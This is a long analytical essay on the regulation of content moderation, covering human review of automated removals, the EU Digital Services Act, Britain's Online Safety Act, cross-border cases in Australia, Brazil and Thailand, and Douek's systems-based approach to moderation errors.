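In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He concludes that requiring oversight makes faulty systems appear legitimate and shifts responsibility from the institution that chose the system to the employee who approved its result. Applied to moderation, his argument implies that a user whose post was wrongly deleted is worse off with a reviewer who approves nearly every deletion than with openly automated decisions, because she gets the same wrong decision and the company can now assure her that a person looked at her case.

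YouTube's experience in 2020 suggests that platforms should keep some human reviewers. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review and accepted that it would make more mistakes. Removals nearly doubled, to 11.4 million in the three months from April to June, and the share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed rose from about a quarter to about half. The reviewers had evidently been preventing many mistaken removals. Today's software is much better, so the benefit of human review has probably shrunk.

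Green's objection is strongest against routine approval at the first stage, where the reviewer sees the software's verdict and little else. It is weaker on appeal, because the user can supply facts that the software never had, such as who she is, what she meant and what was happening locally. Companies can also counter automation bias by hiding the software's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own, or by showing arguments for both outcomes, which made those volunteers much harder to mislead. Independent review is slower, and reviewers will see more disturbing material if software no longer warns them of it, so companies should reserve independent review for disputed posts.

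A second language model might check the first more consistently than a tired contractor and would cost far less. If models keep improving, it may eventually make fewer mistakes. But two models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same errors. A company also answers for its staff in a way that users understand, since a human reviewer can admit that the rule itself produced an unjust result and ask a manager to change it. Human review is therefore worth requiring when someone contests a decision, and the law should test whether that review catches errors as well as whether it took place.

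### Britain and the United States

The OSA requires services to have complaints procedures that are easy to find and use, and to take appropriate action when a complaint is justified. Users can complain that a service wrongly removed their post as illegal, or that it used detection software in a way its terms did not provide for. Ofcom's codes recommend that services reverse wrong decisions and, where necessary, adjust automated tools so that they do not remove the same content again. The DSA does not spell out this useful second step. The largest services will have extra duties, such as providing fast complaints procedures for journalistic content.

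The Act does not require a statement of reasons as detailed as Article 17's. It has no equivalent of Article 21, though ministers may require the largest services to provide outside dispute resolution. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also moved British privacy law away from the European rule by replacing the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, though it kept tighter limits where sensitive data is involved. People can still learn of a significant decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. The 2025 Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so British courts will face the same question about hurried reviewers.

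In the United States, no general federal law entitles users to a reason, an appeal or a human reviewer. Copyright law is the main exception. If a platform removes a video after an infringement notice, the user can send a counter-notice, and the platform must normally restore the video within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The Take It Down Act contains no such procedure, so a person whose lawful photograph is removed after a false complaint must rely on the platform to restore it voluntarily.

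Texas tried to go further in 2021 with a law that required large platforms to explain each removal and decide appeals within 14 business days. Florida required a detailed justification for each decision. One federal appeals court upheld Texas's requirement and another blocked Florida's as too burdensome, but the Supreme Court set aside both rulings in Moody. The courts have not settled whether forcing a company to justify millions of editorial decisions would unduly burden its own speech. In Europe, the user's right to an explanation comes first, and the company's freedom of expression plays little part in the argument.

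## One moderation system under many national laws

A user's rights after a removal depend on where she lives, and so does whether her post was illegal. A cartoon that mocks a prophet is lawful in France, which has no offence of insulting a religion. In Germany, it could break section 166 of the Criminal Code if it were capable of disturbing the public peace. The DSA mostly leaves each member state to define what is illegal, so these differences remain. The differences are wider outside Europe. German law bans the slogans of Nazi organisations and Thai law bans insults to the king, while American courts would strike down either ban.

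A platform that shows the same posts in 150 countries can respond to these conflicts in three ways. It can apply its own rule globally and ignore local law, but a court may then fine it or a government may block the service. It can geoblock a post wherever it is illegal, by estimating each viewer's country from their internet address. Or it can apply the strictest national rule everywhere, so that the cartoon disappears in Lyon because it is an offence in Germany, and people in Norway cannot read jokes about kings that are illegal in Thailand.

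Most large platforms combine the first two approaches, enforcing their own terms worldwide and geoblocking some of what remains. Applying the strictest rule everywhere appeals to smaller companies because they don't need software to locate viewers or lawyers to compare statutes. But it lets the least tolerant government set the limits for everyone, and sometimes laws conflict, so no single rule satisfies them all. A company that applied German bans worldwide could have broken the Texas law against removing posts for their viewpoint, if the courts had let Texas enforce it.

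### Uniform decisions across the EU

Papaevangelou and Votta measured how often platforms distinguish between European countries. They collected 439 million statements of reasons that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube filed between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. Each statement lists the countries where the decision applies. In 99.13% of cases, the platform applied its decision across the EU or the wider European Economic Area, which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. About half of all statements left out Iceland. The other 0.87% of cases came to almost four million decisions, or about 31,000 a day. Germany accounted for 588,000 of these, France for 432,000 and Italy for 323,000.

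TikTok filed 235 million of the statements, so the total partly reflects one company's practices. But Facebook, which filed 96 million, also made almost all its decisions at the European level. Only TikTok, YouTube and X varied their decisions enough between countries for the researchers to study them separately.

The 99.13% mostly reflects the companies' preference for their own terms, which apply everywhere, rather than agreement among European countries about speech. The figure also leaves out removals ordered by a court or authority, which are the most plainly national, because platforms need not file a statement for them. It covers the database's first four months, before the recent growth in automation.

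Decisions limited to one country were more likely to begin with a report from a user or another outsider, and more likely to be made by people. They also took longer. TikTok's median delay for decisions limited to France was more than 30 days, and YouTube's median sometimes exceeded 100 days. X's filings are too unreliable for such a comparison. Papaevangelou and Votta see a conflict between speed and attention to context. That is plausible, but they measured the delay from the date of the content to the date of the decision, so part of it may be time before anyone complained.

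Because the statements do not show the language of the posts, the researchers looked at staffing instead. TikTok reported 687 French-speaking and 167 Dutch-speaking moderators, and YouTube reported 176 and 24. More reviewers in a language might allow more decisions by hand, but nobody can test this without language data. The companies also counted their staff differently.

### An Australian order for the whole world

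On 15 April 2024, a man stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, New South Wales. The next day the Australian regulator eSafety ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. Some other companies had already deleted their copies altogether, but X agreed only to geoblock the posts in Australia. eSafety objected that many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which defeat geoblocking by routing a connection through another country. It asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts worldwide.

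The court granted a temporary order on 22 April and refused to extend it on 13 May. Justice Kennett (2024), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, gave reasons that can be set out in four steps:

1. Under the Australian statute, a post is "removed" when no user in Australia can reach it. This includes people in Australia who use a VPN, so geoblocking does not fully remove a post.
2. The company must take only the steps that it is reasonable to require. What is reasonable may depend on cost, technical difficulty, the time allowed and the interests of other people.
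3. A worldwide block would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country may see. This conflicts with the comity of nations, the respect that states owe to one another's authority, and Parliament had not clearly authorised it.
4. The notice therefore did not require a worldwide block.

Kennett would have refused the order even if he had read the statute differently. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce it, and people could still find the video on other sites. eSafety dropped the case in June 2024, so the court never gave a final ruling.

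The third step rests on reciprocity. If Australia may hide a video from Norwegians, Thailand may hide a cartoon from them. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* points out that eSafety had placed the video in the statute's most severe category, which also includes child sexual abuse material, and that there are established reasons for deleting such material everywhere. But other states accept worldwide orders against child abuse images because nearly all of them ban such images, whereas many would treat footage of a widely reported crime as news. Whether other countries also ban the material therefore seems a better test for a worldwide order than how severely one country classifies it. The EU's highest court did not rule out worldwide orders in its Glawischnig-Piesczek judgment, so national courts in Europe may still face this choice.

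Comity limits only what a state may order. Kennett had no doubt that X could have justified choosing to delete the posts worldwide. A regulator can therefore get posts removed worldwide by asking informally, even where comity prevents it from ordering the removal, and users abroad will probably never learn that a foreign official asked.

### Brazil's new liability rules

A government with a large market can enforce its orders without American courts. In August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, blocked X throughout the country after the company defied orders to suspend accounts and closed its Brazilian office. He set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to get around the block. X returned in October, after suspending the accounts, paying its fines and appointing a legal representative.

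The court then changed the law on liability. Under a 2014 statute, the Marco Civil da Internet, a platform generally owed damages for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The Global Network Initiative's *From Shield to Scrutiny* lists two exceptions, for intimate images and copyright. The official summary, STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, describes the two disputes before the court. One concerned a fake Facebook profile used to insult people, and the other a group on Orkut, Google's former social network, that called a teacher "ugly" and "unbearable". On 26 June 2025, the justices held by eight votes to three that the general rule was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy.

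The court settled the final wording on 17 June 2026. An entry in a Stanford University database, WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, sets out four main rules:

- For insults and defamation, a platform is still liable only if it disobeys a court order.
- For other crimes and unlawful acts, it is liable if it leaves content up after a private notice, unless it reviewed the content diligently and can show reasonable doubt that it was unlawful.
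- For paid advertisements and artificially spread content, the court presumes that the platform was at fault, and the platform may prove otherwise.
- For the mass circulation of certain serious crimes, such as terrorism and child abuse, the platform must act without any notice. It is liable under this rule only for a systemic failure, so one missed post is not enough.

The fourth rule effectively requires detection software. Under the STF text of 2025, a platform's measures are adequate only if they provide the highest level of safety that the state of the art allows for its type of service. The duty therefore grows whenever the technology improves.

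The ruling treats mistaken removals far more gently. If a court restores a lawful post that a platform removed under the fourth rule, the platform owes the author nothing. The 2026 revision allows platforms and users to ask a judge to prevent a removal, but few users will know about the removal in time. The law firm Trench Rossi Watanabe notes in *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026) that the justices did not limit the duty to remove posts to manifestly unlawful content. A cautious company therefore has reason to delete doubtful posts.

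This matters most for politics, because the list of serious crimes includes antidemocratic acts, which cover attempted coups and publicly inciting hostility between the armed forces and the constitutional powers. Brazil's criminal code exempts criticism of those powers, journalism and peaceful protest. But suppose that during a disputed election someone posts "The army should remember whom it serves" above a photograph of Congress. She may be calling for a coup or warning against one, and the platform is liable only if it wrongly leaves the post up, not if it wrongly removes it. The court will hear four more appeals on platform liability on 16 December, with Google and Facebook among the appellants, according to *Brazil Supreme Court Sets Dec 16 Tech Case* (Mann, 2026).

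### Thailand's ban on insulting the king

Brazil's list targets attacks on democracy, while Thai law protects a head of state from criticism. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code sets a prison term of three to fifteen years for anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, queen, heir or regent. Thai courts can also order platforms to block illegal posts.

In 2020, Pavin Chachavalpongpun, a Thai academic living in Japan, ran a Facebook group about the monarchy with more than a million members. That August, the Thai government demanded that Facebook block the group and threatened legal action. Facebook blocked it inside Thailand but said it would challenge the demand in court. People elsewhere could still read the group.

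By the reasoning of the Australian case, geoblocking the group was the right way to comply, because Thai law governed only what people in Thailand saw. But the block cut people in Thailand off from a group discussing their own king. Geoblocking stops one country's censorship from spreading to others and does not help citizens of the censoring country unless they use a VPN.

### The international human rights test

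Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information across frontiers. A state that restricts this freedom must show that the restriction meets three conditions:

1. **Lawfulness.** A law must authorise the restriction, and it must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids and for officials not to apply it as they please.
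2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must actually serve that aim, restrict speech no more than the aim requires, and do less harm than it prevents.

Section 112 does badly on the third condition. Thailand is a party to the Covenant, and the committee of experts that monitors compliance has expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs, since heads of state are legitimate targets of political criticism. The German ban on Nazi slogans does better because it exempts art, research and reporting. For the Wakeley video, proportionality leads to much the same result as comity, since geoblocking would serve Australia's aim with far less effect on other people's speech.

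Because the Covenant binds only states, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed in April 2018 that companies write the same principles into their own terms. In an August report, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, Kaye (2018) described AI as often the first line of defence against posts that break a platform's rules, and noted that nobody outside the companies knew how often it acted without human input. He warned that too much confidence in automated decisions could weaken scrutiny of them and leave people without a remedy. Machine-learning systems can also reach conclusions that their designers did not foresee, which is hard to reconcile with the first condition.

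The UN Special Rapporteur's remark that AI struggled to assess context is now dated, because language models do this much better. He also observed that governments were pressing for fast automated removal, and that pressure has since grown, as India's three-hour deadline shows. Digital Watch's *UN Special Rapporteur explores AI implications for human rights* highlights his recommendation that states ensure AI develops in keeping with human rights standards, which would mean governments limiting their own pressure on platforms.

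### A common standard when laws conflict

The Covenant is attractive as a common standard. Nearly 90% of the world's countries have ratified it, according to *But Facebook's Not a Country* (Benesch, 2020). Large platforms prefer one set of rules for the world, and citing a treaty gives them a better answer to a government than citing their own community standards.

Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, shares the aim but doubts it will be achieved. She suspects that companies have adopted the language of human rights so readily because it hardly constrains them. The UN's principles on business and human rights, which ask companies to respect these rights, are not binding. Outsiders lack the information to check compliance, and in hard cases the law has no agreed answer. Companies then gain legitimacy without changing what they do. Celeste, Palladino and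 colleagues (2022), in *Digital Constitutionalism*, likewise find only general principles in international law. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, objects that the approach transfers power to experts while appearing to empower the public. Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, questions whether the criticisms prove that human rights law itself is inadequate.

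Much of the criticism holds for hate speech. Article 20(2) of the Covenant, which the Rabat Plan interprets, requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Cato Institute points out that American courts would not permit a ban that broad, and the United States ratified the treaty with five reservations, five understandings and four declarations. A company that consults lawyers on whether the Covenant supports removing a hateful but non-violent slogan worldwide will get different answers.

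The test is more useful for ruling restrictions out. A secret rule fails the first condition whatever its content, and a ban on mocking a king fails the third on almost any reading. The test also sets fairly definite procedural requirements. *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (Sander, 2020) treats transparency and oversight as a separate part of a human rights approach, alongside the content of the rules. Countries that disagree about blasphemy can still agree that users should know under which law their posts were hidden.

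None of this overrides national law. Facebook could not have defended itself in a Bangkok court merely by showing that section 112 violates the Covenant. Under the UN principles, companies in this position should obey local law while honouring human rights as far as they can. A company can insist on a written order, read it narrowly, appeal, geoblock the post instead of deleting it, and publish the demand. The Covenant can therefore serve as a common standard for a company's own rules and for its conduct under laws that conflict with it. A company that finds even this conduct impossible can leave the country, which protects its principles but may deprive local users of their last open forum.

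### A separate rule for each country

Until recently, enforcing each country's speech law by software required thousands of labelled examples of that country's offences. Few companies would have paid for a set covering Estonian law, for example. Language models can be used without collecting thousands of examples for each country.

Large platforms could afford to check doubtful posts separately under the law of every EU country. The best model in the Bluesky test cost slightly more than a cent per post, so checking a million posts a day under the laws of all 27 countries would cost about $330,000 a day. Checking each post only under the laws of the three countries where most of its viewers live would cost about $37,000 a day.

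Separate rules for each country could improve accuracy and protect speech. If a model could reliably tell that the prophet cartoon raises a problem only under German law, the platform could leave it up in France and 25 other countries. The model could also apply the German exemption for art, which a broad global rule might ignore. Users in small countries would benefit most, because companies have had little reason to learn their laws.

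The gain depends on the model following the rule it receives, and the experiments on German criminal law and on conflicting moderation policies found that models often respond to how offensive a post sounds instead. Such a model would return much the same verdict under all 27 national laws, whatever legal justification the company gave for each. Errors would also accumulate across countries. If each of the 27 national checks wrongly flagged 1% of lawful posts, and the mistakes were unrelated, 24% of lawful posts would be hidden in at least one country. Real mistakes would overlap, so the share would be lower, but each additional rule could still increase it. Higher error rates in some languages would make the outcome worse for some countries.

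The opposite worry is that a model will faithfully follow a repressive rule. The Thai government could supply a paragraph defining insults to the king, and the platform could search every Thai post for them the same day. A language model can look for nicknames and sly comparisons that a keyword filter would miss. The expense and delay of searching used to protect dissidents, because a company could honestly reply that it was impossible to find every such post. Meta can no longer say so everywhere, since a few countries already require it to restrict posts automatically.

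Legal duties that depend on technical capacity increase the pressure. Brazil judges whether safety measures are adequate by the state of the art, and in Australia Kennett listed expense and technical difficulty among the factors that may limit what a regulator can require. Cheaper and better models weaken both limits, so these duties can become stricter without new legislation.

Companies could reduce the danger by using software to enforce any country's rules against fraud or child abuse, but acting on bans against political criticism only when a court or authority identifies a particular post. Each removal of political criticism would then follow an order that someone could publish or appeal. A government could still require automatic removal by law, and the company would have to comply, challenge the law or leave the country. If companies published the software's instructions for each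 country, citizens and users abroad could at least see what a government had asked the software to find.

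## Judging the system instead of the single post

If companies published the instructions they give their software, outsiders could see what each system is supposed to do. They would have to examine thousands of its decisions together to learn what it actually does, but the rules on reasons and appeals cover one decision at a time. Evelyn Douek argues that the law should focus less on individual decisions and more on the system.

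### Which errors to prefer

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) opens with Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical masks, which was meant to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later, Facebook's software was obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff, while scammers' mask advertisements still got through. With the software it had, Facebook could have relaxed the filter to help the volunteers or tightened it to catch more scammers, but it couldn't do both.

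Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, develops the argument further. Taken together, the two articles argue as follows:

1. A platform that makes millions of decisions will get some of them wrong, whoever or whatever makes them.
2. With a given technology, a company can usually reduce wrongful removals only by missing more violations, and the reverse.
3. The people who design the system therefore choose which mistakes will be more common, before anyone has written the posts in question.
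4. Free expression competes with other interests, such as safety and privacy, so the law cannot assume that one kind of mistake is always worse.
5. Appeals come after the design choices and reach only the cases that users contest, so they leave those choices largely untouched.
6. Lawmakers should therefore make companies state, justify and test their choice of errors, and should not punish isolated mistakes.

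The first premise is hard to dispute, even now that models have improved. At Facebook's volume, even one mistake in a thousand would mean more than 180,000 wrong decisions in half a year. The second and third premises describe what a company does when it sets a threshold.

The fourth premise departs from American free speech doctrine, which strongly favors letting harmful speech through over silencing protected speech. Douek offers the spam filter as a trade-off that people already accept, since it loses some legitimate mail and now provokes few complaints. But nearly everyone agrees that spam should be removed, while people who disagree about what counts as hate speech are less likely to accept a filter's mistakes as reasonable.

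Appeals are a biased sample of moderation errors. Douek told Hendrix (2022) on the podcast *The Sunday Show* that Meta's Oversight Board had received 20 appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed for every appeal from someone who wanted another person's post removed. Facebook is unlikely to be 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up, so a company that learned only from appeals would neglect the victims of posts it had missed. Appeals can still reveal a fault in the system, as YouTube's did during the pandemic.

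Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, objects that Douek presents a false choice between individual cases and systems, because the cases are part of the system. She also fears that Douek's approach would undo procedural protections that campaigners fought for. She denies that earlier scholars ignored systems, and the passages she quotes from their books support her. The two are closer on policy than their dispute suggests, since Douek's 2021 article says that accepting errors creates a need for some way to challenge and correct them.

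Douek bases her approach to regulation on banking, where independent audits check that a bank has proper controls rather than punish each unlawful use of its services. She also wants companies to publish annual moderation plans and to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth. Reports based on leaked documents had described other departments at Facebook interfering in enforcement decisions. Separating the staff could prevent such interference, while an appeal might correct only a single decision.

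### Four articles of the Digital Services Act

The DSA puts a version of this idea into law for very large online platforms. Under Article 34, a company must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
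- harm to public debate, elections or public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must consider how its recommender systems, moderation systems, terms and advertising contribute to these risks. Moderation software therefore counts as both a protection against harm and a possible cause of it. If YouTube's terrorism classifier regularly deletes satire like the Belgian user's clip, YouTube itself should identify this as a risk to free expression.

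Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, with particular attention to their impact on fundamental rights. YouTube might raise its removal threshold, or send clips with a voice-over to a reviewer. These changes would help later satirists, but the Belgian user would still need the complaint procedure to get her clip restored.

Article 37 requires the company to pay an independent firm to audit it every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. Article 40 lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works. It also gives approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks, and requires companies to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public.

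Douek had reservations about this design. She thought it very difficult to judge how much risk particular speech poses to society, and preferred to assess the risk that a company fails to enforce its own rules. She also doubted that the DSA's individual complaint rights would improve decisions. Users have since won millions of reversals, which is evidence against her view on that point.

### What the assessments and audits reveal

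Companies must publish their assessments and audit reports, though they may leave out confidential information. The assessments typically follow a format from corporate risk management, in which a company rates a risk without safeguards, lists its safeguards and rates the risk that remains. The safeguards include moderation software. In March 2025, a coalition of European civil society groups reviewed the first round and complained that the companies had published too little data to show whether their measures worked.

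The European Commission has criticised individual assessments on similar grounds. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta had not adequately assessed how likely fraudulent advertisements were to spread on Facebook and Instagram or how serious the consequences could be. The risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports. Either the safeguards were not reducing it or Meta was not measuring it properly, and in both cases readers could learn little from a list of safeguards.

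Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes two more examples. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". It also found that the marketplace Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommender system promoted illegal products.

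An audit can be accurate and still reveal little about the software, because Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and a company with poor software can comply with it. A useful auditor would also ask, for example, how YouTube arrived at its strangely low recall. Article 35 allows a tougher audit because it requires effective measures, but it does not define how effective they must be, so auditors depend heavily on benchmarks the company has set for itself.

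### Britain's safe harbour

In Britain, a company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice is treated as complying with the law, and the codes also cover the quality of moderation. They recommend that large services, and those with several serious risks, set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and have enough staff and training to meet them. Ofcom lets each company decide how high to set the targets.

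A company that follows every recommendation in the British codes may still miss many threats and remove many harmless posts. In Britain, it has a strong defence against both complaints, because adopting the codes' safeguards for free expression also counts as meeting the duty to consider users' expression. Under the EU's DSA, the Commission can still find that the company's measures were not effective.

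The British approach gives companies certainty, which matters most to small ones without large legal departments. It also risks locking in today's methods, a danger Douek warns about, although Ofcom can revise its codes. The European approach responds better to results, but companies cannot know in advance how much they must do, so they may remove more lawful speech to be safe.

### What the Commission has enforced

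Only the Commission can enforce the systemic risk duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. On 5 December 2025, it imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026), X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to impersonation scams, and its advertising archive was neither transparent nor reliable. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X also obstructed researchers' access to public data. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected.

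The Commission was much busier in 2026. It fined Temu €200 million over its risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* sets out a later preliminary finding that Temu had not taken adequate measures against illegal products. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes the binding promises it accepted from Meta in November. The table lists the main steps from December 2025 to early December 2026.

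| Company or service | Step | Subject | Does it concern moderation software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Fine, €120 million | Checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access | No |
| Temu | Fine, €200 million | Risk assessment | No |
| Facebook, Instagram | Preliminary finding | Children under 13 | Indirectly, through the detection of underage accounts |
| TikTok, Facebook, Instagram | Preliminary findings | Addictive design | No |
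| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos | Preliminary findings | Risk assessments and age checks | No |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | No, it concerns recommendations |
| Temu | Preliminary finding | Measures against illegal products | Indirectly, since screening listings is one such measure |
| Facebook, Instagram | Commitments accepted | Reporting and appeals | No, it concerns the procedures around it |
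| Facebook, Instagram | Preliminary finding | Fraudulent advertisements | Yes, in part |

Only the last entry directly faults a company's detection. The Commission found that Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of fraudulent advertisements, often automatically. In an earlier case, the Commission examined the software more closely, provisionally finding in June 2025 that AliExpress's proactive moderation had systemic failures that dishonest traders could exploit.

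The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* identifies two priorities in the Commission's record: assessing and mitigating risks, and transparency. Under the first, the Commission criticizes detection software only for finding too little. It does not accuse any company's software of deleting too much lawful speech in any of the steps in the table, although Article 34 covers that risk too. One reason may be that officials can see a fraudulent advertisement that stays online, but need the company's data or complaints from users to find a wrongly deleted post.

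### Repeated mistakes behind a good average

A company can meet a sensible overall target and still keep failing the same people. For example, a Kurdish news site in Germany might publish 500 videos a year and lose 60 of them because its footage shows the flag of a banned group. If the platform wrongly removes 0.1% of all videos, its error rate looks excellent, and an auditor who draws a random sample will probably never see the site's videos.

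Douek wants the harm from errors spread fairly, so she would presumably ask the auditor to check error rates for separate groups. But an auditor can check only groups that somebody has thought to define, and "Kurdish news sites" may not be one of them. The site's complaints would reveal the problem much sooner, particularly if the company had to examine similar complaints together. Douek proposes something like this, which she calls aggregated claims.

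A good average also does not resolve the editor's own complaint. A hospital cannot defend a negligent operation by pointing to its low death rate. Douek replies that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision, even in criminal cases. That is true, but courts give the accused a hearing, and an audit gives the editor no hearing. The DSA is right to require both audits and individual appeals, since each reveals mistakes that the other misses.

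### Official influence over lawful speech

A duty to reduce risks to public debate or public health inevitably affects lawful posts. The Commission cannot use Article 35 to ban a lawful opinion, but it can find that a company's measures against such a risk were inadequate. A company that fears a fine may demote opinions the Commission never mentioned. This would be what Balkin calls collateral censorship, and there would be no order for a court to review.

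An EU official has already shown how this might happen. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, wrote to Musk to remind him of X's duties under the DSA and warn about the spread of harmful content. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, which suggests it recognised the danger, but X had already received the warning.

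Rachel Griffin, a scholar of European platform regulation, objects to risk management itself. She argues that whether a platform should restrict a hateful joke or a misleading election post is a political dispute. When the law treats it as a risk, the company writes the first account of the problem, auditors and officials comment on it, and the people affected have little say. The Temu and Meta cases support her, because both companies described their risks in ways that suited them. But the Commission rejected those descriptions, which partly answers her objection. Other critics can also challenge such descriptions once they are published, though only after the company has framed the question.

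Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law and a former Google lawyer, is more concerned about how the process changes moderation. In 2024, she argued that laws such as the DSA are turning moderation into a compliance function like a bank's. Auditors need things they can count, so companies have reason to prefer standard categories and documented steps to judgments about context, such as recognizing a local joke, which auditors can't easily check. Keller has also questioned whether every minor decision deserves the DSA's paperwork, although she accepts that consequential ones do, such as YouTube's deletion of Syrian war footage. This second criticism supports Douek's doubts about individual procedures, but the first is an argument against Douek's own remedy.

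Defenders of audits can answer that companies already count removals and set quotas for reviewers, so the choice is whether to make those figures public. That is a persuasive argument for disclosure, but it does not remove the pressure to focus on whatever is easiest to measure. Regulators could reduce that pressure by having local experts judge samples of difficult posts.

Douek prefers to test a company only against its own rules. This would keep officials further from lawful speech, but it would also put the rules themselves beyond criticism, including the one that led Facebook to remove *The Terror of War*. Klonick doubts that even this version is modest, because it would place the least visible parts of moderation under a new government agency.

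So far the Commission has mostly pursued cases about scams, illegal goods, child safety and addictive design, and none of the penalties in the table is for failing to suppress a political opinion. This is somewhat reassuring, but the table lists only formal decisions, so it doesn't show how common informal pressure is.

### Audits that rely on the company's figures

The company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and supplies most of the evidence. Article 37 limits conflicts of interest, for example by restricting the other services an auditor may sell to the company. But banking shows that formal independence is not enough. The German payments company Wirecard received clean audits for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

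If a platform's own reviewers decide which removals were wrongful, an auditor can confirm only that the software's decisions match the company's. Accountants do not face this problem, because a bank balance does not depend on the bank's opinion. Douek recognised part of the problem in 2021, when she asked regulators to verify independently that rising removal figures did not simply reflect worse decisions.

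Outside researchers can supply the missing judgment if they can obtain the posts. X's fine therefore matters more for moderation software than its subject suggests, because researchers who cannot collect public posts cannot test how many violations a system misses. To measure wrongful removals, they also need the deleted posts, and Article 40 reserves access to that internal data for approved researchers. A regulator could strengthen audits by making companies run their software on posts that independent experts have labelled and the companies have not seen beforehand.

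### Gillespie's question about size

Gillespie suggests that some platforms may be too large. Douek replies that breaking them up would leave the same amount of speech to moderate, spread over more companies. She is right about the volume, but Gillespie also objects to the power of one company to make the same mistake everywhere.

Gillespie objected that an accuracy figure leaves out who suffers the errors. System-wide regulation addresses this fairly well, since a good risk assessment would have to identify those people. It does much less about who decides contested values, because a company can describe every risk of its rules and still keep them. In *The Fact of Content Moderation* (2023), Gillespie adds that researchers need not solve the industry's problems on the industry's terms. An annual report that compares error rates and recommends a better threshold stays within those terms,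 and it may make automation at the largest scale look more responsible than it is.

The DSA also lets the Commission question the service itself. On 6 November 2026, it provisionally found that TikTok's For You feed drew users into repeated videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that an official told journalists the case addressed a business model. The Commission can challenge a harmful feature instead of asking for better software to control it. In August 2024, after the Commission had opened an investigation, TikTok agreed to permanently withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded TikTok Lite users for watching videos. The withdrawal comes closer to what Gillespie wanted than any audit of a classifier, though it removed one feature and left TikTok as large as before.
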